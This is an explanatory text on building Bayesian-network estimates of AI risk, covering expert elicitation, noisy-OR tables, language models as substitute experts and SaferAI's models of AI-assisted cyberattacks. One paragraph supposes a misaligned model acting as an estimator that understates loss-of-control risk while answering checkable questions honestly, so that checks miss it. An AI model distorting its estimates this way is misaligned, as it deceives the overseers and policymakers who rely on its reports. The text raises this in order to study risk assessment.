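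*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes a similar problem with calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Forecasts can pass the standard tests and still be unreliable for extreme events. Testing forecasts of rare events directly takes many cases. To reject a 1% forecast as too high at the usual 5% significance level, the event would have to be absent from 299 independent trials.

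When 38 of the 172 questions in the largest tournament on existential risk had been resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on them and their beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because the unlikely events in the questions did not happen. The modeller therefore cannot use these scores to decide whether the sceptical or the concerned forecasters have the better prior.

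### Calibrating a prior

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives slow feedback and the lack of good short-term substitutes as reasons why tournaments suit this subject badly. Scoring forecasters is more useful for C, since questions about AI progress get answers within a few years. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%. A prior for C taken from either group would probably have been too low. But the four surprises came from one burst of progress, so they aren't independent errors and don't justify a large, precise correction.

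For disasters, the modeller can check whether the priors together imply a believable total. If someone entered 18 of the MIT and Queensland risks as separate nodes without parents, each at 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their separate risk estimates into one because they did not ask experts about the joint probability and the risks are likely to be correlated. Some risk categories also overlap. For example, a bioweapon made with AI's help could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Before using these figures in a Bayesian network, a modeller would need to include the risks' common causes and define the categories more clearly.

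The same check applies to a disaster whose probability the network calculates. Suppose a trusted forecast that uses the same definition of a cyber disaster gives it a probability of 2%. The example network calculates 2.8%, and lowering the prior of C to 11% would make it match the forecast. If the forecast were 1%, no prior above zero would match it, because A has a 1% chance even without the capability. The modeller would then have to reconsider A's table.

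Forecasts for different horizons should also be consistent. The probability of a catastrophe can't fall as the period is extended, and AIRO's forecasts meet this condition. They imply that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.01% over the first 12 months, about 0.14% from then until 2030, 0.29% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.14% from 2050 to 2100. The fourteenfold rise after the first year is possible, but it needs an explanation, perhaps the arrival of a more dangerous capability. A network that used these figures should show the probability of that capability rising over the same years.

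If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the expert panel's overall and conditional forecasts would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress at the 2030 horizon, 25% at 2050 and 38% at 2100. These figures should be equal, since all three questions concern progress by 2030. Intermediate rates of progress and the use of medians could explain the difference, but a modeller would want to ask about it before using the 2100 figures.

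Language models often fail checks of this kind. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the models' forecasts of events in stock returns. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 2.8%, event B 1.08%, and at least one of them 5%. A bettor can pay the forecaster $3.88 in total for two bets, one paying $100 if A happens and the other paying $100 if B happens. The bettor then sells the forecaster a bet paying $100 if at least one happens, for $5, and makes at least $1.12 whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the question could increase tenfold.

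These tests can be run without waiting for a disaster. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that consistency between conditional probabilities had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, though some other checks revealed little about it. Coherent forecasts can still be wrong, since a forecaster could give every disaster a probability of zero and be perfectly coherent.

### Evidence already in the prior

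Years without the event are as easy to count twice as the benchmark scores in the previous section. Suppose an expert's estimate of 1% a year already takes ten such years into account. If the expert's opinion is given the weight of ten observations, entering those years again would halve the estimate to 0.5% without any new evidence.

The risk of double counting is greater with AIRO because its models search for recent news every week. A benchmark result from last month may already have raised the forecast, and entering it in the network would then count it twice. The models may also have read the expert panel's figures, in which case agreement between the forecast and the panel is weak confirmation. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

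The safest approach is to fix a date for the prior, record the evidence behind it, and enter only evidence that appears after that date. Weekly forecasts make this fairly easy. A modeller can use AIRO's forecast from the week before a major benchmark result as the prior, then enter the result through E. The modeller can compare the next week's forecast with the network's posterior, but should not enter it as further evidence.

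## Obtaining the conditional probabilities

A network usually needs many more conditional probabilities than priors. The uncertain nodes in the example network need at most two numbers each, but a node with ten yes/no parents needs 1,024. At three minutes per question, an expert would spend 51 hours on that node, mostly on combinations of circumstances that nobody has thought about before.

Intermediate nodes can shrink the table. If the ten parents form two groups of five, and each group acts on the child through a single new node, the three tables have 32, 32 and 4 rows, or 68 in total. This works only if the new nodes capture everything about their groups that affects the child. Other shortcuts keep the parents as they are and assume a rule for how their effects combine.

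### Noisy-OR

The noisy-OR rule assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself, and that each has its own independent chance of failing to do so. Suppose we replace C as the parent of a cyber disaster (A) with three AI capabilities: finding software flaws, writing malware and deceiving employees. Their strengths, meaning the probabilities that each would produce a disaster by itself, are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A leak of 0.01 covers all causes missing from the network, and equals the probability that A already has when C is false. If all three capabilities exist, a disaster fails to happen only if all three and the leak fail to cause one, so

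P(A | all three) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.501, or 50.1%.

For the other rows, we leave out the factors for the missing capabilities. With only malware and deception, the probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 28.7%. The rule needs four numbers here instead of eight, and 11 instead of 1,024 for ten causes.

The modeller has to check whether an expert's answer includes the leak. If the leak were 10% and an expert gave a 30% chance of disaster with only the first capability present, that capability's strength would be 1 − 0.7/0.9 = 22%, not 30%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak is important but set it to zero in their cyber models for simplicity. In our example, this would only reduce the 50.1% to 49.6%. But it would also reduce the probability of a disaster without any of the capabilities from 1% to zero, which assumes that the model includes every possible cause.

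Noisy-OR fails when causes are dangerous only in combination. For example, if an attacker needs all three capabilities, the true probability might be 1% with two or fewer of them and 50% with all three.

| Capabilities present | True probability | Noisy-OR based on each capability alone | Noisy-OR adjusted to fit the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Any one | 1% | 1% | 21% |
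| Any two | 1% | 1% | 37% |
| All three | 50% | 1% | 50% |

An expert who considers each capability alone will correctly say that it adds nothing, so the rule misses the danger completely. Raising the strengths to fit the last row makes the rule predict danger in other rows where there is none. The modeller could instead add a node that is true only when all three capabilities exist, and make that node the parent of A.

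The rule also gives the wrong probability if the causes fail for the same reason. Suppose half of all targets have a defence that stops all three kinds of attack, and the strengths of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are averages over targets with and without it. The probability of A given all three capabilities is then 41%, not the 50.1% that the rule gives. Making the defence a parent of A would fix this.

### Ranked nodes and interpolation

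Ranked nodes suit variables with ordered states such as low, medium and high. The modeller places the states on a scale from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average of the parents' positions, and spreads the child's probability around that average. Suppose the three capabilities are the parents of a node for the attacker's overall strength, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If their states are high, medium and low, the average is 0.61, near the top of the medium range. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker's strength is medium with a probability of 71% and high with a probability of 29%. A full table would need 54 numbers, but this method needs only three weights and a standard deviation. Its drawback is that one capability can make up for another. An attacker who can't get into a system at all could still rate as medium because of excellent malware.

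Modellers can also ask experts about a few rows and interpolate the rest. Suppose C had five levels, and the experts put the chance of a cyber disaster at 1% for the lowest and 10% for the highest. A straight line gives 5.5% for the middle level, while multiplying by the same factor at each step gives 3.2%. Both methods would miss a sudden jump at the fourth level, so it is worth asking about at least one row in the middle.

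### How conditional questions go wrong

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to turn expert knowledge into priors, notes that most people struggle to express what they know as probabilities. They will give a number if asked, but it may reflect very little thought.

Experts can also misread conditional questions. In the example network, the probability of a cyber disaster is 10% if the capability exists, but the probability that the capability exists is 71% if a cyber disaster happens. An expert may hear the first question and answer the second, because it is easy to imagine a disaster and conclude that advanced AI was probably involved. Entering 71% in A's table would raise the overall probability of A from 2.8% to 15%. Another expert might give the probability that the capability exists and a disaster happens, which is 2%, and entering that would lower the overall probability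 to 1.2%.

Experts are less likely to miss the condition when the question asks for counts: "Imagine 100 worlds in which this AI is available. In how many does a cyber disaster happen?" Training experts in conditional probability also helps. In *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020), a case study of a medical test, the analysts gave two experts this training before questioning them. They also asked for a low value before the median, to keep the experts from anchoring on the median.

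Experts may understand the condition but imagine a different scenario. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) found an example in *Scalable Delphi*, which repeated a human study of ransomware with panels of language models. The information sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 if it does. The question was about the payment if the victim pays, but in each panel four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. A network with a separate node for whether the victim pays would then apply the 30% twice. After Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, the GPT-5.1 panel's median was within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

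Review by another expert can catch some wrong numbers. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity reviewer twelve baseline probabilities after altering three of them, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than errors that follow from an assumption the reviewer shares.

### Three ways to question a group

Many elicitation procedures derive from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately over several rounds, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons.

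The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. For the row of A's table where C is true, it would work as follows:

1. Each expert studies the evidence and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the two limits.
2. The experts compare their answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They try to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but do not have to agree.
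3. Each expert gives a second set of answers.
4. The facilitator combines the second answers mathematically.

Obtaining the probabilities takes a lot of work when a network has tens of parameters and needs answers for about five levels of AI capability. Murray and colleagues report that a single cyber model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills. To save time, the researchers do not ask how AI would change probabilities that are already above 85% without it.

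The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is designed to produce a single distribution that the whole group can accept. The facilitator first teaches the experts some probability and statistics. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, describe two ways to elicit each expert's distribution. In the roulette method, experts place chips in bins to form a histogram. With 20 chips, each one represents a probability of 5%. In the quartile method, experts give the values that divide their distribution into four equally likely parts. The group then discusses the differences between the experts' distributions and agrees on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the arguments.

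Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below their 5th percentiles, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above their 95th percentiles.

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and one true value falls below the expert's range, four in the lower middle, five in the upper middle and none above. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance 68% of the time, so the calibration score is 0.68. A second expert, whose ranges are far too narrow, has four values below, one in the lower middle, one in the upper middle and four above, and scores about 0.000005. Cooke's method multiplies calibration by a score for informativeness, which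 rewards narrower distributions, but the overconfident expert still gets almost no weight. If the two experts put the chance of a cyber disaster given C at 10% and 40%, equal weighting gives 25%, while Cooke's method gives about 10%.

Good seed questions are hard to find because they should require the same kind of judgment as the real question, and there are no known answers about AI disasters to draw on. As the previous section showed, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions about existential risk had almost no correlation with their long-term beliefs. Seed questions also take time. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), three neurology specialists answered ten seed questions so that the analysts could weight their estimates of five parameters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points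 out that an expert who knows every answer exactly can look badly calibrated, because none of the true values fall outside the expert's ranges.

### From ranges to distributions

Suppose an expert's best guess for A given C is 10%, and the expert is 80% confident that the value lies between 5% and 20%. A computer can search for a beta distribution with about 80% of its probability between those limits. Beta(3.5, 25.5) fits well and gives the opinion the same weight as 29 observations. Its mean is 12%, higher than the best guess, because the range extends further above 10% than below it. Using the mean in A's table would raise the overall probability of A from 2.8% to 3.2%.

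Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities and a related form, the PERT distribution, for quantities such as damage. Its mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If experts estimate damage of $1 million to $9 million, with $2 million most likely, the mean is $3 million. In this method, the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not how much attacks vary. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably understates the risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling extreme cases separately.

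When experts disagree, the analyst can mix their distributions or ask them to agree on one. Suppose that if C is true, an optimist gives A a probability of 2% and B 1%, while a pessimist gives 18% and 9%. If they agree on the averages, 10% and 5%, the chance of both disasters is 0.5%. If the analyst instead gives each expert's full set of numbers half the weight, the chance is 0.8%, because whoever is right about one disaster is probably right about the other. Murray and colleagues preserve this link by drawing all the numbers for each run of their simulation from one randomly chosen expert.

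Requiring experts to agree on a number makes them more likely to discover that they were answering different questions. But it can also produce a narrow range around a value that nobody believed at the start. IDEA keeps some of the benefit of consensus without forcing agreement, by having experts discuss the question and then pooling their final answers.

### A pilot with one benchmark and one step

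*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., March 2025) tested IDEA on a single step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group uses deceptive emails to gain access to a large American company, installs malware, and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the probability that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded and the group had access to the AI. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated this probability at 25% without AI.

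The researchers described AI capability using five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. For each task, they asked how likely the malware step was to succeed if that task was the hardest the AI could solve. The answers amount to five rows of a conditional probability table.

Of 20 invited experts, 11 accepted, nine attended the two-hour online workshop and seven finished. The researchers excluded two of the seven, who had misread the question. Each task took 15 minutes, with seven and a half for reading and a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for a revised estimate. The table shows the averages of the published final estimates, which come from seven experts for the two easiest tasks and five for the others.

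| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the probability of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. They then interpolated between the five tasks with a Bayesian method that gives less weight to estimates the experts disagreed on.

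The two groups saw the same material but reached different conclusions. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve hard technical problems would help them greatly. Group B replied, in effect, that real malware development is messier than a self-contained exercise and that few criminals know how to use AI well. For the hardest task, the gap between the groups was 34 percentage points, three times the difference Group B saw between the easiest and hardest tasks. The average of 58% is far from both groups' views. It also depends on how many experts stayed in each group, and weighting the groups equally would give 55%.

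The discussions also changed individual answers. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30%. Another decided to pay less attention to how hard a task was and more to whether it resembled a real network. Participants also asked what defences the company had, how long the attackers had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt pressure to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. A random order could test for this, and a scenario that answered the participants' questions in advance would remove some ambiguity. Neither change would resolve the disagreement about whether the benchmark is informative about real attacks. Murray and colleagues suggest measuring the step more directly, for instance with an uplift trial.

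### Language models as substitute experts

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so several teams have tried using them instead of experts. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, used them to generate priors for simple predictive models. Human experts can improve these priors by describing what they know in ordinary language. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues see promise in this approach for fields with little data, but note that it was tested on structured tasks such as clinical classification, which are less ambiguous than AI risk. They also report that Selby and colleagues found that language models can produce informative priors but favour well-documented subjects and disagree with each other.

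In a SaferAI technical report, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models estimate cyber risk. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, the models could judge the difficulty of Cybench tasks, gave higher risk estimates for more capable AI, and adjusted their estimates sensibly for stronger attackers or better defences. Their estimates also resembled those of one of the two human groups in the pilot. These tests show that the models' answers are coherent, but an estimator whose probabilities were all half the correct values could pass most of them.

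Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy more directly by giving panels of five simulated experts most of the results from three cybersecurity benchmarks and asking them to predict the rest. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other results. On the questions from the March 2025 pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. SaferAI's later ransomware study, Barrett et al. (December 2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also found close agreement on probabilities. However, predicting a benchmark result from similar results is much easier than predicting what criminals will do with the AI.

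The simulated panels were less reliable at estimating their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Giving one model five expert personas also adds little diversity. In the ransomware study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before seeing a summary of the panel's views and by 0.5 points afterwards, while the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and an analyst who wants independent opinions should at least use models from different developers.

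Jackson and colleagues raise the deeper problem that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular. The estimator and the system under assessment may have similar blind spots. As models become better at recognising evaluations, an estimator might also distort its answers deliberately. Suppose a misaligned model supplied B's table and gave the chance of a loss-of-control disaster given C as 1% instead of 5%. The overall probability of B would fall from 1.08% to 0.28%. Checks against known answers might not reveal this, since the model could answer those questions honestly and distort only the answers that nobody can check.

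Human experts can be biased too, particularly if they work for AI companies. But they are less likely to share the biases of the system they are assessing, and policymakers may trust them more. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight. It would make sense to use language models for the many checkable questions about attack steps, and to reserve scarce human experts for the disputed rows of nodes like B.

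### Narrow questions or the total?

All these methods assume that a modeller should ask about the parts of a risk and calculate the total. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger questioned this in a 2026 exchange about SaferAI's networks. He suspected that cybersecurity experts would do better if they saw everything a new AI model could do and estimated the annual damage directly. Surveys sometimes ask for the total in this way. For example, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked experts for the annual risk of a major epidemic given certain AI capabilities.

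Roger worried mainly that multiplying the parts can leave out the considerations that matter most. Suppose that if C is true, criminals make 100 attempts at a disastrous cyberattack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 9.5%, close to the 10% in A's table. If better odds attracted three times as many attempts, it would be 26%. If defenders instead halved the chance of success of each of the original 100 attempts, it would be 4.9%. With both reactions, it would be 14%. Multiplying fixed factors leaves out these reactions, which an expert estimating the total may take into account.

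Jakub Kryś, replying for SaferAI, reported that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. Roger answered that this agreement could be misleading, because experts who agree on every part but still disagree about the total must disagree with the model the organisers chose to combine the parts. Kryś thought the disagreement might instead come from experts imagining different scenarios, which narrow questions make easier to detect. He conceded that asking for the total directly might have the advantage of averaging over different interpretations, and that SaferAI had not tested this.

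Kryś also cited *Uncertain Judgements*, a textbook on elicitation, which refers to studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 that favoured breaking a judgment into parts. He noted that the studies are old and may not apply to AI risk. Breaking a judgment down can help because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose a direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3, while each of three narrower estimates is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the three errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2. If they all go in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 3.4, slightly worse than the direct estimate. This could easily happen if an expert overestimates AI in general.

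Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that experts answering narrow questions may each imagine a different way of carrying out a step, so the combined numbers may not describe any coherent attack. But a single total would not show defenders which step to block, and one of SaferAI's reasons for building the networks is to identify the main sources of risk. That is a good reason to ask narrow questions even if direct ones turn out to give more accurate totals.

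Kryś said that SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare them, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts. A good experiment would randomly divide a pool of experts into three groups and give them all the same evidence. One group would estimate the totals directly, another would answer narrow questions for a network built by the organisers, and the third would build its own network before answering. If only the organisers' network did badly, the problem would be its structure, not the narrow questions.

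The experiment would need dozens of outcomes that become known within a year or so. Researchers could predict how often AI agents complete a whole simulated intrusion, where every step can be observed as well as the final result. This would test how well the parts combine, but not how criminals and companies react to each other. Forecasts of reported ransomware losses in different industries would also test those reactions, although the outcomes would be less independent and the records less reliable.

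## A full case: nine networks for AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI's study of cyberattacks combined most of the methods described so far, from expert elicitation to random sampling, and carried them through to estimates in dollars. Its report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, appeared in December 2025, and later papers cite it as Barrett et al. (This is Steve Barrett of SaferAI, not the Anthony Barrett who drew a fault tree with Seth Baum.)

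The study covers nine kinds of attack, each with its own Bayesian network. Every network estimates the expected damage per year as

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

Each factor that AI might change has a parent node for the AI's performance on a hacking benchmark. The study compares a baseline, in which attackers get no real help from AI, with two other settings: the best AI of late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that can reliably do every task in the benchmarks.

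Barrett et al. chose the nine attacks by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to another, or unlikely to benefit from AI.

| Attack | Attacker | Expected damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Amateur | Higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft using purchased passwords | One to three criminals | Higher |
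| Stealing passwords for resale | One to three criminals | Higher |
| Knocking online services offline | Criminal syndicate | Higher |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | Criminal syndicate | Higher |
| Ransomware, large companies | Criminal syndicate | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power utility | Leading state-level institution | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major power utility | Leading state-level institution | Higher |
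| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top unit of a leading state | Lower |

Since the selection favoured attacks where AI should help, we can't conclude from seven increases out of nine that AI helps most cyberattacks.

### One scenario without AI

The most detailed example concerns ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers also steal data and threaten to publish it.

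Barrett et al. start from about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assume that 200 of these are teams of about ten people, that 40% of the teams target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through unpatched software. This leaves about ten teams. They treat the percentages as independent, although teams that choose smaller victims may well prefer simpler methods.

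They estimate 200 attempts per team per year, a 6.4% chance of success, and about $0.8 million of damage per success, most of it the cost of recovery. The result is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

As a rough check, they calculated that each team would collect about $2.1 million in ransom a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. Scaling this up to all ransomware attackers gives about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The check covers only ransom payments, which make up a fifth of the estimated damage.

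Each of these inputs also has a range, which for the number of teams runs from 1 at the 5th percentile to 40 at the 95th. When fitting the beta and PERT distributions described earlier, Barrett et al. treat each best guess as the most likely value, because studies suggest that experts tend to give the most likely value when asked for a best guess. The mean can differ greatly from the most likely value. A PERT distribution that runs from 0 to 70 teams and peaks at 10 has about 95% of its probability below 40, but its mean is 18. The expected damage is therefore probably well above the $102 million obtained by multiplying the most likely values.

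### Is the previous step enough?

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of its steps. Barrett et al. take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, and include a tactic only if the attack would fail without it. In the ransomware baseline, attackers have a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running their software, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of reaching other machines and 80% of completing the encryption. Multiplying these gives 10.9%, and including four further steps that usually succeed lowers the result to 6.4%.

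Some preparatory steps have a probability of 100%. Better preparation still helps an attacker, but Barrett et al. count that help in the later steps to avoid counting it twice. This works only if the experts remember to include it there.

Multiplying the step probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole attack if each one is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Barrett et al. ask experts to condition only on the previous step, and argue that this is equivalent because the whole attack fails if any step fails, but that reason is not sufficient. In the three-step attack used earlier, each step succeeds with probability 0.8 if C is true and 0.1 if it is false. Learning only that the second step succeeded raises the probability of C to 67%, while learning that the first two both succeeded raises it to 94%. Conditioning only on the second step therefore gives the third a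 57% chance of success instead of the correct 76%.

| Number of steps | Correct answer | Conditioning on the previous step only | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.3% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 2.5% | 0.08% |

The claim does hold if success at one step implies success at every earlier step. If "the second step succeeds" means that the attacker has completed both steps, then knowing that the second succeeded is the same as knowing that both did, and the shortcut gives the correct 10.3%. Experts may well understand the question this way, since an intruder moving between machines must already have got in. But the order of steps in the calculation need not match their order in the attack, and attackers may use the same tactic several times. Asking for the probability "given success at everything listed so far" would be safer.

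Barrett et al. add that the benchmark node helps to account for correlations between steps, but it does so only to the extent that a score establishes what the AI can do. In the example network, a high benchmark result raises the probability of C to 43%, and each step then has a 40% chance of success. Multiplying the chances of the three steps gives 6.4%, but the correct probability that all three succeed is 22%.

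With the shortcut, the network still gives the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but Barrett et al. acknowledge that it can't give the probability of success at one step given success at another.

### From benchmark scores to a risk level

Barrett et al. considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench, which the pilot had already used, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had offered rewards for. BountyBench's tasks have no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers had a language model rank them in four ways and combined the results.

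Neither benchmark fits every factor. They used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays, because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an AI could encrypt the victim's files. Performance on these puzzles is weak evidence about negotiation, and the human experts disagreed strongly about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at extortion.

The benchmark node's state is the hardest task the AI can solve, and experts assume that the AI can also solve all the easier ones. Real models don't behave so neatly. The best BountyBench result that Barrett et al. had for late 2025 was 12.5%, from an OpenAI coding agent that solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. They added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of ranks, starting from 1, whose sum did not exceed it:

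1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105.

They therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. The experts' answers describe an AI with different skills from the one in the data.

For the human estimates, which covered fewer tasks, Barrett et al. used a task that they rank 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, they should have used the third-easiest task under their rule, and the human estimates for late-2025 AI are probably too high.

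Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that its developer could run. Three ways of converting this score into the hardest task the model could solve gave nearly the same answer.

The network has no separate node for capability, and its arrows run directly from the benchmark to the attack steps. Training on the test questions would therefore raise its risk estimate even if the real risk had not changed, as in the example network with its benchmark arrow reversed.

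### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds of estimates. There were ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so every expert had to provide 50 best guesses, along with ranges, confidence levels and reasons. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so SaferAI used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies.

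The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities was greater for harder benchmark tasks. Some argued that technical skill is not the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang, because newcomers need the gang's acceptance and sometimes a large deposit. Others expected AI to help new groups start without a gang.

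A few answers may have been mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same estimate for every task, though this expert may have judged the benchmark irrelevant.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. A human expert then reviewed the answers for implausible values. SaferAI also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human panel's. The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

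The panels' agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because both started from the same baseline and a step that already succeeds 80% of the time can improve by at most a quarter. Quantities have no such ceiling, and errors in them multiply. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low, even with the right probability of success. In the study, the human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language models'.

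The comparison cannot show which panel was right, because nobody knows the true values. The language models sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one, although the prompt said that the AI could solve both. Barrett et al. suggest that the models may have been judging how relevant a task was to the attack, or that their own difficulty ranking was wrong.

As described earlier, each run of the simulation uses only one expert's numbers, which has a large effect when factors multiply. Suppose one expert thinks AI will triple each of three factors and another expects no change. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average increase by a factor of 14, the midpoint of 27 and 1. Mixing their answers would give only 8, because many runs would combine tripled factors with unchanged ones.

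A few high estimates can therefore dominate the average. This seems to have happened in the human results, where the mean is higher than at least 75% of the simulated values.

### Higher risk, with two exceptions

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with late-2025 AI than at the baseline, and higher still with an AI that had saturated the benchmarks. For ransomware against smaller companies, the language models' estimates gave the following yearly damage.

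| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Saturates both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The baseline's $102 million was calculated by multiplying the most likely value of each factor, which generally doesn't give the most likely value of the total. Its closeness to the $103 million therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference.

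Barrett et al. report that uncertainty grew with AI capability in almost every scenario. In the table, the range also widens in dollars, but it narrows in relative terms, since the top is about 200 times the bottom for late-2025 AI and about 96 times for the stronger AI. The human panel's estimates became more prone to extreme values as capability rose, while the language models' estimates showed no clear pattern.

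The networks also estimate an attack's probability of success separately from the number of attacks. Late-2025 AI raised the probability of success in every scenario except espionage and data theft with purchased passwords. The number of attacks grew most for phishing and for that same kind of data theft, so AI could lead to more attacks without making each one more likely to succeed. Barrett et al. also found little evidence that AI would let criminals move on to larger victims in ransomware attacks, and mixed evidence for attacks on power utilities.

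Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. One reason was that the language models' estimates accounted for the possibility that AI tools would mislead or hinder skilled attackers. Small reductions compound, so lowering each of four factors by 10% lowers their product by 34%. But according to the same models, the best attackers could avoid most of this trouble. An attacker who finds a tool unhelpful can also stop using it.

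The other reason was an artefact of the ranges. The baseline often had a long tail of high values, while the language models tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges. For example, the earlier distribution ran from 0 to 70 teams, with a peak at 10 and a mean of 18. If a language model predicts that AI will increase the number of teams slightly, and gives a most likely value of 12 and a range from 5 to 25, the mean falls to 13 even though the most likely value has risen.

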